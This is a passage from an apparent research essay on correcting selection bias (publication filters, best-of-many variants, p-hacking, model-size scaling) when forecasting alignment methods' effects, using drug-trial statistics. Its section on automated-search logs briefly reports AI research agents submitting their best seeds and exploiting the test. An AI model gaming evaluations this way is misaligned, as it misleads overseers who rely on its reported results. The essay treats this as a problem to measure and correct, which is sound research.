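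| Kind of method | Prior mean | Prior standard deviation | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known class that usually works well | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.86 |
| Known class that usually works poorly | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.68 |
| Known class with an average record | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| New class | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.81 |

Less is known in advance about the new method than about one from an average known class, so its test result counts for more and is discounted less. Its true effect also remains more uncertain after the test, and a company planning a large training run should take that into account.

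### Three shapes from drug trials

The adjusted estimate also depends on the shape of the distribution. Wiklund and Burman compared three shapes for the true effects of drugs, all with an average of 1:

- **Spike plus normal:** half the drugs do nothing at all, and the effects of the rest follow a normal curve with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.6.
- **Exponential:** small effects are the most common, and larger ones become steadily rarer.
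- **Log-normal:** almost every drug does something, most effects are modest, and there is a long tail of larger ones. This would make sense if laboratory work had already removed the drugs that do nothing.

They then assumed that a company goes ahead with any drug whose phase 2 result is statistically significant. To be significant, the result had to be at least 1.86 with 20 patients per arm and at least 0.59 with 200. The last column below, which is an addition to their table, applies the normal formula to the average selected result, using the correct mean and standard deviation for each shape.

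| Patients per arm | Shape | Share going ahead | Average selected result | Average true effect | Normal formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Spike plus normal | 29% | 2.79 | 2.08 | 2.02 |
| 20 | Exponential | 23% | 2.82 | 2.10 | 1.96 |
| 20 | Log-normal | 21% | 2.52 | 1.42 | 1.36 |
| 200 | Spike plus normal | 50% | 2.00 | 1.92 | 1.93 |
| 200 | Exponential | 58% | 1.56 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| 200 | Log-normal | 75% | 1.22 | 1.14 | 1.17 |

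With 20 patients per arm, the results overstate the true effects by about a third for the first two shapes and by more than three quarters for the log-normal. With 200 patients per arm, the overstatement nearly disappears.

The three distributions differ in spread as well as shape, although Wiklund and Burman describe them as differing only in shape. The standard deviation is about 1.1 for the spike plus normal, 1.0 for the exponential and 0.53 for the log-normal. These differences in spread explain most of the contrast. Given the right mean and spread, the normal formula comes within 0.14 of the true average in every row, even though none of the distributions is normal.

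The distribution's shape matters more for individual results, especially extreme ones. Suppose a drug scores 4 in the small trial. If true effects are exponential, the best estimate is 3.1, while the normal formula gives 2.6. If they are log-normal, the figures are about 2.3 and 1.7. Both distributions have long tails, so an extreme result is more likely to be genuine than the normal formula implies.

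Wiklund and Burman's rule, which subtracts from a trial's estimate the squared standard error divided by the average true effect, also follows from an exponential distribution of true effects. The exponential density is proportional to e^(−kθ), where θ is the true effect and k is 1 divided by the average true effect. Multiplying this density by the normal curve for the trial's error gives a normal curve of the same width, shifted down by k times the squared standard error.

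With 20 patients per arm, the squared standard error is 0.9, so the rule subtracts 0.9 from every result. With 200, it subtracts 0.09. The derivation extends the exponential curve below zero, so the rule also lowers negative results. Wiklund and Burman consider this harmless because companies would drop those drugs anyway.

The rule also worked fairly well on log-normal effects. Wrongly assuming a spike-plus-normal distribution was riskier, because it corrected high results too much and could push low ones up. With 200 patients per arm, for example, it turns a result of 1 into about 1.2, because under that assumption drugs either do nothing or have an effect near 2.

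To see which shape fits the effects of real drugs, Wiklund and Burman collected 1,077 company-sponsored phase 2 trials from ClinicalTrials.gov. They converted each trial's p-value and sample size into an approximate effect size. The exponential and log-normal curves fitted reasonably well, and better than the spike plus normal. The pattern was similar across seven disease areas.

This is weak evidence against a spike at zero. A p-value doesn't show whether the drug or the placebo did better, so the data contain no negative effects, and a harmful drug would look like a helpful one. Many trials in the registry reported no p-value. Wiklund and Burman also matched only the mean of each curve to the data, so a spike combined with a wider normal curve might have fitted as well as the other two.

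They use a much larger spike themselves in an example about testing existing drugs against COVID-19. They suppose that 150 of 200 drugs do nothing. After trials with 50 patients per arm, about nine useless drugs and nine useful ones go on to phase 3. The shape of the distribution therefore depends on how carefully someone screened the candidates before the first trial.

### A shape for alignment methods

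Researchers can try an alignment method in an afternoon, so many untested ideas reach the small study, and some have no effect. Researchers submitted ideas to Chen and colleagues for seven failures, and for three of them every human idea scored zero. These scores exaggerate how often methods have no effect, since a method scored zero if it failed on one benchmark or damaged the model's general abilities, but they don't suggest that nearly every method works.

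Some methods also do harm. Chen and colleagues audited a deception method from the bottom of the leaderboard that had a slightly positive benchmark score. The model's Petri score worsened from 7.5 to 8.1, a statistically significant change. The log-normal and the ordinary exponential both exclude negative effects, so neither describes alignment methods as a whole well. They might suit methods that have already passed several independent tests.

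A spike at exactly zero isn't right either, because any training changes a model at least slightly. A mixture of two normal curves, like the one Qu and colleagues mention for drugs, seems more realistic. One curve is narrow and centred on zero, for methods that do almost nothing. The other is wider and centred on a useful benefit, with a tail below zero.

Suppose 60% of methods have effects centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1 in log-odds, and the other 40% have effects centred on 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Each measured effect has a standard error of 0.3. A method with a measured effect of 0.4 has an adjusted estimate of 0.24 under this mixture and 0.38 under a single normal curve with the same mean and spread. For a measured effect of 1.2, the estimates are 1.05 and 0.95. The mixture lowers modest results more than the single curve does because they probably come from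 methods with little or no effect, and it lowers strong results less because they almost certainly come from methods that work.

A mixture of two normal curves has five parameters, compared with two for a single curve, and a few dozen noisy results won't determine all five. So the single curve is a reasonable starting point. A researcher can then try a plausible mixture and check whether the estimate for the method in question changes enough to affect the decision.

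### Estimating the spread from few methods

Whatever the shape, the correction depends heavily on σ, which is hard to estimate from a small portfolio. Suppose the true σ is 0.5 in log-odds and every test has a standard error of 0.3, so the formula should keep 74% of a method's lead. The usual calculation subtracts the error variance from the variance of the results. With 48 methods, it would typically give a σ between 0.36 and 0.63, and the formula would keep between 59% and 82% of the lead. With eight methods, σ could come out anywhere from 0 to 0.83, and the formula could keep anywhere from none of the lead to 88% of it.

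An estimate of zero is a particular problem because it implies that all the methods are equally good and that the best score was pure luck. This happens often when the true spread is small. With eight methods and a true σ of 0.22, the calculation gives zero more than a quarter of the time.

Bayesian statisticians give σ its own prior and average over all the values that fit the data, rather than relying on one estimate. With few methods, that prior can strongly influence the result. *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (Gelman, 2006) shows this with data on coaching for the SAT, an American admissions test, in eight schools, where σ is how much the benefit of coaching varied between schools. With a uniform prior, which treats every value of σ as equally plausible, the data supported anything from 0 to about 20 points.

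He then tried the inverse-gamma distribution, a popular choice because it simplifies the calculations. With both of its settings at 1, it put most of its weight on values of σ between 0.5 and 5 points, and the resulting estimate of σ mostly reproduced the prior. With both at 0.001, which statisticians had often used to express ignorance, the peak near zero was even sharper. The schools' results could never rule out a σ of zero, so they couldn't counteract a prior that strongly favoured values near zero.

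Qu and colleagues suggest an inverse-gamma prior for σ² in drug portfolios, with both parameters set to 0.001. This prior probably did little harm with 48 arthritis trials and a spread well above zero, but it could matter a good deal in a small alignment data set. For example, if eight methods have results with a standard deviation of 0.37 in log-odds and a standard error of 0.3 each, the formula keeps about 40% of the best method's lead under a uniform prior on σ, but less than 30% under the inverse-gamma prior.

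*On the half-Cauchy prior for a global scale parameter* (2011) adds that the inverse-gamma can be especially misleading when many true effects are close to zero, which may well be the case for alignment methods. However, in the simulations of *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021), the inverse-gamma generally gave shorter intervals than the main alternative, and they contained the truth about as often. Its estimates of σ were usually more biased.

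Gelman recommends starting with the uniform prior unless there are fewer than about five groups. When he kept only three of the eight schools, the uniform prior left a long tail of unreasonably high values for σ, which would have meant too little correction. With one or two groups, it leads to no correction at all. For small data sets he prefers a half-Cauchy prior, which is highest at zero and falls slowly, with its scale set somewhat above the spread he expects. He used a scale of 25 points for the three schools.

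A later post on his blog, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters* (2018), favours a half-normal prior with a standard deviation of 1. On the log-odds scale, this makes a σ above 2 unlikely. That seems to leave ample room for alignment methods, since with a σ of 2, a method one standard deviation above average would multiply the odds of good behaviour by about seven compared with an average one. In the example with eight methods, this prior gives nearly the same answer as the uniform one. With only three or four methods, the choice of prior will probably matter more, and testing several more methods could do more to settle σ than refining the prior.

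## How publication differs from a drug company's decision

Testing more methods gives a better estimate of σ only if the data set includes the failures as well as the successes. A drug company can include its failures because it has the results of its own failed trials. Someone who collects alignment results from published papers sees only those that passed the publication filter, which is the set of decisions by researchers, reviewers and companies about what to report.

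The drug-trial correction also works for alignment methods if a laboratory applies it to its own complete records, but not if the effect distribution comes from published results alone. With published results alone, the formula in simple cases removes none of the selection bias on average.

### The drug rule on paper and in practice

Qu and colleagues describe a rule in which the company sets a threshold for one outcome and runs a large study only if the small study reaches it. In their diabetes example, the drug has to lower HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, by at least 1.5 percentage points more than placebo. The proof applies to this rule because the decision depends only on the number that goes into the formula.

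Real companies also think about safety, cost and other drugs they could develop instead. *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results* (Adda, Decker and Ottaviani, 2020) measured how much the early result matters. The study collected 12,621 p-values for the main outcomes of 4,977 trials in the American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, and checked which company-sponsored phase 2 trials had led to a phase 3 trial of the same drug for the same condition.

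A better phase 2 result made a phase 3 trial only moderately more likely. In Qu and colleagues' fitted model, a result three standard errors from zero has about twice the odds of leading to phase 3 as a result one standard error from zero. Secondary outcomes had much less influence, which fits their assumption that companies decide mainly on one outcome.

The phase 2 results showed no suspicious jump at the usual threshold for statistical significance. This is reassuring for the correction, because the effect distribution comes mostly from early trials. The phase 3 results were less reassuring, because the share of significant results in company trials rose from 45.7% in phase 2 to 70.6%. Some increase is expected, since companies drop drugs that do badly. This selection explained all but 3.4 points of a 21.9-point rise for the ten largest companies, but left 18.4 points of a 25.8-point rise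 unexplained for smaller companies.

That calculation assumes a drug's phase 3 result will be as many standard errors from zero as its phase 2 result. Regression to the mean would lower that number in phase 3, while the larger number of patients would raise it, so the unexplained part isn't a direct measure of misconduct. But the smaller companies' phase 3 results were abruptly more common just past the significance threshold than just short of it, and larger trials can't cause that jump. Adda and colleagues think some of these companies concealed results that fell short.

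Qu and colleagues tell companies to include negative studies, but their own arthritis distribution came from published phase 2 trials. If some failed trials were never published, the distribution's average effect of 0.244 is too high.

The table compares a drug company's decision with publication in alignment research.

| | Drug company | Alignment publication |
|---|---|---|
| What gets a method through | Mainly the main outcome, with safety and cost | A large effect, a new idea, or both |
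| Failed small studies | On file, and often in a public registry | Mostly unpublished |
| The number reported | An outcome chosen in advance | Often the best variant, run or benchmark |
| The large study | In the registry, even if its results are missing | Invisible unless the company describes it |

### Unpublished failures

Nobody seems to have measured how many failed alignment methods go unpublished, but other parts of machine learning give some idea. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed attempts to speed up fluid simulations with machine learning. Of 82 papers that compared a new method with a standard one, 76 reported that the new method was better and only four that it was worse. The new methods were probably not that good, because when McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons against a stronger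 standard method, the standard method did better in seven.

Psychology offers a more direct comparison. Some journals accept Registered Reports, which they commit to publishing before anyone knows the results. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) summarises work by Scheel and colleagues, who found positive results in 96% of 152 ordinary papers but only 44% of 71 Registered Reports. Researchers may save riskier ideas for Registered Reports, so selective publication may not explain the whole difference.

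The incentives in AI are similar. *Reproducibility* (2025) lists the usual reasons for not publishing a negative result: journals reject it, writing it up takes time, and few people will cite it. Gelman adds that researchers who report honest, smaller estimates struggle to compete with those who report inflated ones.

The proof requires the correct distribution of effects, and researchers violate that requirement when they hide failures. Suppose the effects of a group of alignment methods, measured as the closed fraction, follow N(0.10, 0.20²), and every test has a standard error of 0.10. If researchers publish only significantly positive results, which are those above 0.196, about a third of the methods pass.

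The published results average 0.34, with a standard deviation of 0.12. A statistician who ignores the cutoff subtracts the error variance, as in the arthritis example, and concludes that the true effects follow about N(0.34, 0.06²). This estimated mean is more than three times the true mean. The estimated spread is also far too small, partly because the cutoff removed most of the unlucky results, so chance accounts for less of the remaining variation than the statistician assumes.

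| New result | Adjusted with the true distribution | Adjusted with the published one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

The first row might be a laboratory's unpublished test of a method that barely worked. A prediction based on the published distribution makes that method look fairly promising. The prediction is too high for any result below about 0.44 and too low for any result above it, so a company relying on it would waste money on mediocre methods and undervalue exceptional ones.

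The published methods have an average true effect of 0.29, but their raw results average 0.34. Applying the formula with the published distribution doesn't correct this overestimate, because it pulls equally precise results towards their own average, which stays at 0.34. With a stricter cutoff of 0.30, the estimated σ would fall almost to zero, and the formula would predict nearly the same effect for every method.

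If the statistician knew the true distribution, this filter would do no harm. Publication here depends only on the reported result, so the proof applies and 0.22 is the right prediction for a published 0.25.

### The best of twenty variants

Researchers also choose which version of a method to report. Suppose someone tries 20 equally good variants, each with an independent chance error, and publishes the highest score. On average, that score overstates the true effect by about 1.9 standard errors, or 0.19 in the example above. Selecting the highest score violates the requirement for an accurate error model, as does reporting the best of five training runs. Even with the correct effect distribution, the formula keeps 80% of the excess, so the prediction is 0.15 too high on average.

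The overstatement is smaller if the variants' errors are correlated, as they tend to be when the variants are tested on the same questions. With a correlation of 0.5, it falls to 1.3 standard errors. It is also smaller if the variants really differ in quality. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their own comparison with human researchers, where the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods.

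Companies can also publish results selectively for commercial models. Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only one score. Meta tested 27 private versions there shortly before it released Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good, the best score would have been about two standard errors too high.

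Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model to a leaderboard to see how much luck could affect the scores. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The gap is within the margin of error, but a company that could withdraw the lower score would have gained those places without improving its model. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, though anyone could repeat this test.

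Choosing between random seeds can matter just as much. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three runs of the same recipe for training a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. The scores differed more between seeds than after any change to the data or recipe that the researchers tested. Seeds mattered less in *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which used reinforcement learning on programming problems. Its scores had a standard deviation between seeds of about half a point or less at 32 billion parameters, and 0.7 to 1.0 points at 7 billion. Picking the best of three runs would add less than a point at either size. A laboratory therefore has to measure the variation between seeds in its own training set-up.

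Choosing the best benchmark causes a different problem, because a method may really have a large effect on one benchmark and a small one on another. This happened when Chen and colleagues optimised for a single test of prompt injection. If the researcher reports the benchmark with the larger effect and the company measures something else, the prediction will usually be too high. Testing more questions on the original benchmark won't fix this, because the true effects differ.

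A weak comparison model has the same effect. McGreivy and Hakim judged that 60 of the 76 successful papers they reviewed compared the new method with a poor version of the old one. The more impressive papers were more likely to do this. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that many reported gains from training language models to reason did not hold up well when compared with well-tuned baselines under the same conditions. An alignment method can look good beside a model whose safety training was missing or badly tuned, but the gain will probably be smaller on a company's carefully trained model.

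### How tuning and the filter interact

P-hacking means adjusting an analysis, or repeating a study, until the result is significant. In *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?*, Cai, Pernoud and Xu (2026) show that whether p-hacking makes published results worse depends on how the researcher does it. They compare repeating the study from scratch with making small changes to one analysis, such as dropping an outlier.

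In the model, repeating the study always increases the bias. Small changes increase the bias when the filter is weak but can reduce it when the filter is strong. Without small changes, only results that cleared the threshold on their own get through a strong filter, many by a wide margin. Small changes push near misses just above the threshold, and publishing those results lowers the published average.

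Suppose researchers in the earlier example nudge every result between 0.15 and 0.196 up to 0.196. The average published result then falls from 0.34 to 0.32, a little closer to the portfolio's true average of 0.10.

Cai and colleagues fitted their model to two collections of studies. They estimate that p-hacking may have reduced the bias by as much as 54% in research on behavioural nudges, and increased it by 27% in research on foreign aid and growth. These figures depend on assumptions about the shape of the effects and the costs of p-hacking, so they are only suggestive.

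In alignment research, rerunning a method with a new seed and fresh questions is close to repeating the study, while changing how a grader treats ambiguous answers is more like adjusting the analysis. Reruns are the harmful kind, and automated searches are probably making them easier. A statistician also can't assume that a result should always be discounted more when there was more tuning.

### Rewards for novelty

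Reviewers' preference for new ideas does little damage by itself. If a journal chooses papers for their ideas before seeing the results, an unfamiliar method is no more likely than a familiar one to have tested well by luck. Unfamiliar methods aren't necessarily worse, either. Chen and colleagues ran extra searches on sycophancy and power seeking that required each method to pass a novelty check first, and they report that the more novel methods sometimes performed better.

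The harm comes from rewarding surprising results. A high score is more surprising for a type of method that usually fails, so a journal that favors surprising results will publish more of these scores. Publication then depends on the type of method as well as its score, which violates the requirement that selection depend only on the reported score.

Suppose true effects average 0.20 for one familiar type of method and 0 for another, with a standard deviation of 0.15 within each type and the same standard error of 0.10. A method from the weaker type scores 0.30. The formula predicts a true effect of 0.21 if the statistician uses that type's own distribution, but 0.25 if they pool the two types. When journals favour methods of the weaker type, the pooled predictions for published methods tend to be too high.

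Fitting a separate distribution for each type mostly fixes this, if there are enough results. It won't help if reviewers respond to something the data set doesn't record, such as a persuasive explanation of why the method works. A good explanation might also be real evidence that the method works, and then the prediction for a published method would be too low.

Journals' preference for new results also discourages exact repeats. A researcher who finds that an old method works about as well as expected on another model has little to publish, but estimating how much effects vary between model families requires such repeats.

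### What companies keep private

A company deciding which method to try on its largest model usually knows more than the published score. It may have tested the method on its own small models, or know that a similar idea failed last year. Because the company uses this extra information to choose, as the drug company used its unpublished trial, an outsider's prediction from the published score will tend to be too low for the methods the company tries and too high for the ones it passes over.

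When no company has mentioned a published method, an outsider can't tell whether it is untested or whether several companies have tried it and found no benefit. Drug companies also have private information, but the trial registry at least shows that a large study exists.

The company also chooses which large-study results to disclose. This choice doesn't affect the prediction for a method, but it affects anyone who checks predictions against disclosed results. In the earlier example, the published score was 0.25 and the right prediction was 0.22. If companies ran large studies of many methods with this published score, each study with a standard error of 0.05, and disclosed only results above 0.20, the disclosed results would average 0.29. To an outsider, the methods would seem to work better at frontier scale than on small models, even though model size has no effect in this example.

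Companies publish some of their failures. Anthropic reported the disappointing trial on Claude Sonnet 4, and OpenAI published its test of documents about aligned AI. But we can't tell from these few reports how many other failures there were.

### Estimating the missing results

A selection model estimates how the filter operates and then tries to undo it. Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, describe the filter as a function p(x), the probability that a result x is published. The density of published results is the density of all results multiplied by p(x) and rescaled. A statistician who knows p(x) can therefore weight each published result by 1/p(x), so that it also represents similar unpublished results.

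In the earlier example nothing below 0.196 was published, so the statistician would have no results there to weight and would have to assume how the missing results are distributed. Suppose instead that researchers publish a tenth of the results below the threshold. Out of 60 published results, about 10 will be below it, and each of those represents 10 tests, so the 60 results represent about 150 methods. The published results average 0.28 unweighted. Weighting each by the number of tests it represents gives an average of 0.10, the true mean.

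The correction depends heavily on those 10 papers and on the publication rate the statistician guesses. The estimated mean is 0.16 if the guess is that researchers publish a fifth of the weak results, and 0.05 if the guess is a twentieth.

Andrews and Kasy give two ways to estimate the relative publication rates. One uses repeats of published studies. Without a filter, a first result of 0.30 followed by a repeat of 0.10 should be as common as the reverse. If it is ten times as common, then researchers are ten times as likely to publish a result of 0.30 as one of 0.10:

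p(0.30) / p(0.10) = number of (0.30, then 0.10) / number of (0.10, then 0.30)

The other method compares precise studies with noisy ones. If the filter favours significant results, a noisy study needs a larger estimate to pass, so the published estimates from noisy studies will be too high and their weak results will be missing.

How strongly publication favors significant results varies a lot between fields. Andrews and Kasy estimate that significant results in experimental economics and psychology were over 30 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. In research on minimum wages and employment, significant negative effects were about three times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. For studies of deworming and children's weight, the estimate suggested that insignificant results were more likely to be published, though it was too uncertain to rule out no selection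 at all. A statistician therefore can't apply another field's rate to alignment.

Estimating the rate from alignment papers would be difficult. Someone would have to repeat many small-model experiments on the same models and publish every result. Tests on larger models wouldn't count as repeats, because the effect may change with model size.

The comparison of precise and noisy studies assumes that true effects are unrelated to standard errors. This is doubtful for alignment methods, because researchers who expect a small effect may test on more questions, and those working on bigger models may be able to afford only one training run.

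Private information creates a more basic difficulty, because publication can then depend on the true effect as well as the reported number. Andrews and Kasy extend their model to cover this case. They can still correct individual estimates, but many combinations of publication filter and effect distribution fit the data equally well. A statistician therefore can't tell whether strong methods are common or just more likely to be published.

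Someone predicting the next test also risks correcting twice. Andrews and Kasy correct each study's estimate so that it is as likely to be too high as too low when researchers repeat the whole process with the same true effect. In the first example, this changes a published result of 0.25 to about 0.15. A person predicting the next test should instead use the recovered effect distribution in the ordinary formula, which gives 0.22.

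### Fresh tests and registered attempts

The simplest remedy for reporting the best of 20 variants is to test the winner again. The laboratory trains that variant with a new seed, tests it on new questions, and reports the new score, whatever it is. The ordinary error model applies to this score, which should replace the original one in the formula. On a small model, the retest takes little compute compared with the search.

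The fresh test has to be one that nobody uses to choose between methods. Chen and colleagues used their hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so they call it a validation set. They treat the Petri audit as the test because they didn't use it to select anything.

A retest corrects only for the luck that helped a method score best the first time. If the method was compared with a weak model, it will look just as good the second time. The same is true if the benchmark favors the method and the new questions come from the same source. A retest also can't reveal failed methods that nobody wrote up.

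If a laboratory can't run a new test, it should at least disclose how many variants it tried, so that a statistician can subtract the amount that luck is expected to add to the best score. For 20 equally good variants with independent errors, that amount is about 1.9 standard errors. Subtracting that much would be too much if the variants differ in quality or were tested on some of the same questions.

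Registration deals with unreported failures more directly. Researchers publicly record the method, model and main benchmark of a planned test before they know the result. Even if they never report the result, others know that a test took place.

The number of methods tested can be enough to recover the distribution. In the first example, suppose a registry shows that researchers tested 150 methods and published 50 results, all above 0.196. If all 150 results follow a normal curve, its mean must be 0.10 and its standard deviation 0.22, because only that curve has a third of its area above 0.196 and an average of 0.34 in that part. Subtracting the error variance then gives the correct σ of 0.20. This estimate would be less reliable if the curve had a different shape or results were missing for other reasons.

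Chen and colleagues' search already includes something like registration. Before training a model, each agent writes a short paper describing the method, the data and the training settings. The system freezes the text before any result exists, and an AI monitor checks that the code matches it. This stops an agent from inventing a rationale afterwards, but someone could still publish only the best of the frozen papers, so readers need the full list.

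Few human researchers would register every idea they try in an afternoon, because it would be tedious. They could more realistically register the fresh test of each chosen variant, along with the number of variants they tried before it. Companies could also register trials on large models and later say whether those trials had finished, even if they kept the details private.

The drug registry shows that registration needs enforcement. Adda and colleagues found the clearest signs of concealed results among small companies, and they cite another evaluation in which larger sponsors complied better with reporting rules. They point out that mandatory disclosure might discourage some research. It could do the same in alignment if a company thinks a failed safety trial will embarrass it.

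### Logs of automated searches

Automated searches may produce the most complete records, because the software can save every attempt without anyone writing it up. Wen and colleagues note that researchers typically publish only their final successes, while their agents recorded each negative result and dead end. A laboratory could use such a log to estimate the spread of effects with far less publication bias than in the literature.

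Readers can also use a log to check a paper. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) describes an audit for research written by AI systems. The auditor receives the code and logs of every attempted run along with the finished paper, and checks whether the paper reports only the run with the best test score, which nobody could tell from the paper alone.

A complete list of attempts can still contain inflated scores. When an agent runs many seeds and submits the best one, as happened in Wen and colleagues' search, the log shows only that result. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours of research. With a looser limit, the agents chose their submissions more carefully and exploited the test in the same ways. The log therefore has to include the training runs behind each submission, and the laboratory should retest a random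 sample of methods, including poor ones, on questions the agents never had access to.

Even then, the log covers only the kinds of method that one group of agents tried, on the models they had. A laboratory can use it to predict how another method from the same search would do in a retest. To predict this for a method from elsewhere, the laboratory would need logs from several different searches, and so far laboratories have little reason to share logs of searches in which nothing worked.

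## Separating luck from a real effect of model size

A fresh test on the small model removes most of the luck from a method's score. But the drug model assumes that the true effect is the same in both studies, which may not hold when a laboratory uses the method on a much bigger model. A term for model size is easy to add but hard to estimate, because a real loss of effect looks much like the drop expected when the first score was partly luck.

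### A scale factor

Write θ for a method's true effect on the small model, as before, and φ (phi) for its true effect on the large one. The simplest way to let them differ is a straight line with some scatter:

φ = α + βθ + u, where u ~ N(0, ω²)

The scale factor, β (beta), is the share of a method's true small-model effect that remains, on average, on the larger model. The constant α (alpha) shifts every method's large-model effect by the same amount, as might happen if the larger comparison model is already well trained. The last term, u, is the part of the large-model effect that nobody could predict from the small-model effect, even with unlimited testing, and ω (omega) is its standard deviation. The drug model is the special case where α and ω are zero and β is 1.

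The laboratory knows only the small-study result, s. Its best estimate of θ is the adjusted estimate, m(s), and u averages zero, so

expected large-study result = α + β × m(s)

variance = β² × σ²σ_S²/(σ² + σ_S²) + ω² + σ_L²

Unlike the drug model, this one adds a variance term, ω², for the scatter between sizes and multiplies the remaining uncertainty from the small study by β². The terms add up if u is independent of both studies' errors.

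If a method scores 1.0 in log-odds with a standard error of 0.3, and it comes from a portfolio with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.4, its adjusted estimate is 0.75. With α = 0, β = 0.6 and ω = 0.2, the prediction for the larger model is 0.45. The method multiplied the odds of good behaviour by 2.7 in the small study, so we should expect it to multiply them by about 1.6 in the large one. If the large study has a standard error of 0.2, the 95% range for its result is −0.17 to 1.07 in log-odds.

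More testing on the small model would barely narrow that range. Even a perfect measurement of θ would reduce the standard deviation of the prediction only from 0.32 to 0.28. The scatter also limits how well small-model tests can rank methods. In this example, if two methods are chosen at random, the one that scores better on the small model would also be better on the large model 71% of the time with ordinary small-model tests and 78% of the time with perfect ones.

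### Translating first and correcting second

When the small and large studies differ in more than size, Qu and colleagues recommend that the company first build a model to translate the small-study result into what the large study should show, given the known differences in patients, dose, duration or outcome. The company then applies the selection correction to the translated result. They want the company to settle both the model and the prior before the small study ends.

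For an alignment method, the translation α + βs turns the score of 1.0 into 0.60 and makes the portfolio's mean 0.18, so the method leads the mean by 0.42. The translation also multiplies both the portfolio's standard deviation and the standard error by β, so the formula still keeps 64% of the lead. The result is 0.18 + 0.64 × 0.42, or 0.45 as before.

It is easy to get the second step wrong. The translated result is on the large-model scale, so a researcher might naturally take the prior from the spread of true effects on large models. That spread has variance β²σ² + ω². If the researcher then gives the translated result an error variance of only β²σ_S², the formula keeps this share of the lead:

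(β²σ² + ω²)/(β²σ² + ω² + β²σ_S²)

In the example, the share rises from 64% to 75%, and the prediction rises from 0.45 to 0.50. If ω were 0.4, the prediction would be 0.55. The correction gets weaker as large-model effects become less predictable, which is backwards. This happens because the prior includes u, but the error variance doesn't account for the small study's lack of information about u.

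The safest procedure is to leave ω² out of the correction and add it to the variance of the prediction at the end. Adding ω² to the error variance as if it were ordinary noise gives 0.42 here, which is too low, because u is part of the effect the researcher is trying to predict and so isn't independent of it.

### One slope, two explanations

Suppose a researcher has many methods tested at both sizes and plots the large-model results against the small-model ones. The slope of the line is

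slope = β × σ²/(σ² + σ_S²)

A slope of 0.5 could mean that effects carry over in full but half the variance in the small-study results is noise. It could also mean that the small studies had no noise but half of each difference between methods disappears on the larger model. The table shows both cases for a portfolio with a mean effect of 0.3.

| | Only luck | Only size |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of true small-model effects | 0.125 | 0.25 |
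| Noise variance in the small study | 0.125 | 0 |
| β | 1 | 0.5 |
| α | 0 | 0.15 |
| ω | 0 | 0.25 |
| Slope | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If everything is normally distributed, these two cases produce the same scatter of points, with the same averages, variances and slope, so we could not tell them apart even with a million pairs of results.

Both explanations, luck and model size, also lead to the same prediction. In either case, a method that scores 0.9 on the small model should score 0.6 on the large one, so a laboratory that only wants a forecast, and keeps running small studies of the same quality, doesn't need to know which explanation is true. It does need to know when deciding what to do next. If the problem is luck, a few more training runs on the small model will identify the methods that work, and they will work equally well on the large model. If the problem is size, the method will score 0.9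 on every retest and still score about 0.6 on the large model.

If researchers knew the small study's full standard error, they could separate luck from an effect of model size by calculating the noise share and correcting for it. But published standard errors often cover only the choice of questions and leave out variation between training runs. Suppose the true noise variance is 0.125, as in the first column, but the published figure is 0.05. The researchers would then estimate β at 0.63 when it is really 1, and would wrongly attribute the difference to model size.

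Changing the model family makes it even harder to separate luck from an effect of size. In the earlier example, the standard deviation was 0.5 between methods and 0.4 between families for the same method. With those values, moving to a new family would produce a slope of 0.61 even if both models were the same size and there were no noise.

### Retests and unselected methods

The most direct way to separate luck from a real effect of model size is to retest the chosen methods on the small model, with new seeds and new questions, and then test them on the large one. Regressing the retest results on the first results gives a slope that shows how much of the first results was noise. Regressing the large-model results on the first results gives a second slope, and dividing it by the retest slope gives β.

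A rougher version uses averages. Say the chosen methods averaged 0.80 in their first test, 0.65 in the retest and 0.40 on the larger model. The drop from 0.80 to 0.65 is due to luck, and the drop from 0.65 to 0.40 is due to size or something else that changed along with it. If α is zero, the scale factor is 0.40/0.65, or about 0.6. With only ten methods, standard errors of 0.3 at both sizes and an ω of 0.2, the 95% interval for the scale factor would be roughly 0.2 to 1.0, which is barely enough to show that the effect shrinks.

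O'Brien and colleagues ran something like a retest while studying another question. Their method uses midtraining documents to teach a model that bad behaviour belongs only in a specially marked context. After training on harmful advice, their 120-billion-parameter model gave such advice on 21% of test questions, against 49% for a comparison model. When they retrained it on a new sample of the same quantity of documents, the rate was 26%. The benefit fell from 28 points to 23 with no change in model size. Broader misbehaviour rose only from 17% to 19%, against 41% for the comparison model. This is only one retraining run, but it suggests luck accounted for a fairly small part of the original result.

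It also helps to scale up some methods chosen at random, because selection then can't explain a difference between their average effect on the small model and on the large one. These methods will also cover a wide range of scores, which makes the estimate of the slope more precise. A laboratory may be reluctant to use a large training run on a method that did badly, but testing a couple of mediocre methods at an intermediate size would take much less compute.

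### Five training algorithms at four sizes

Some studies test every method at several model sizes with the same data and code, which removes many other differences. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models on grade-school mathematics problems and reported that the ranking of algorithms reversed as the models got larger. The study tested capability, but developers use the same algorithms to train models towards safer behaviour.

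Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate correct solutions. The other algorithms in the table train it on answers marked as better or worse. The best known of these is direct preference optimisation (DPO), and IPO, KTO and SimPO are variants of it. The figures are gains over the starting model, in percentage points.

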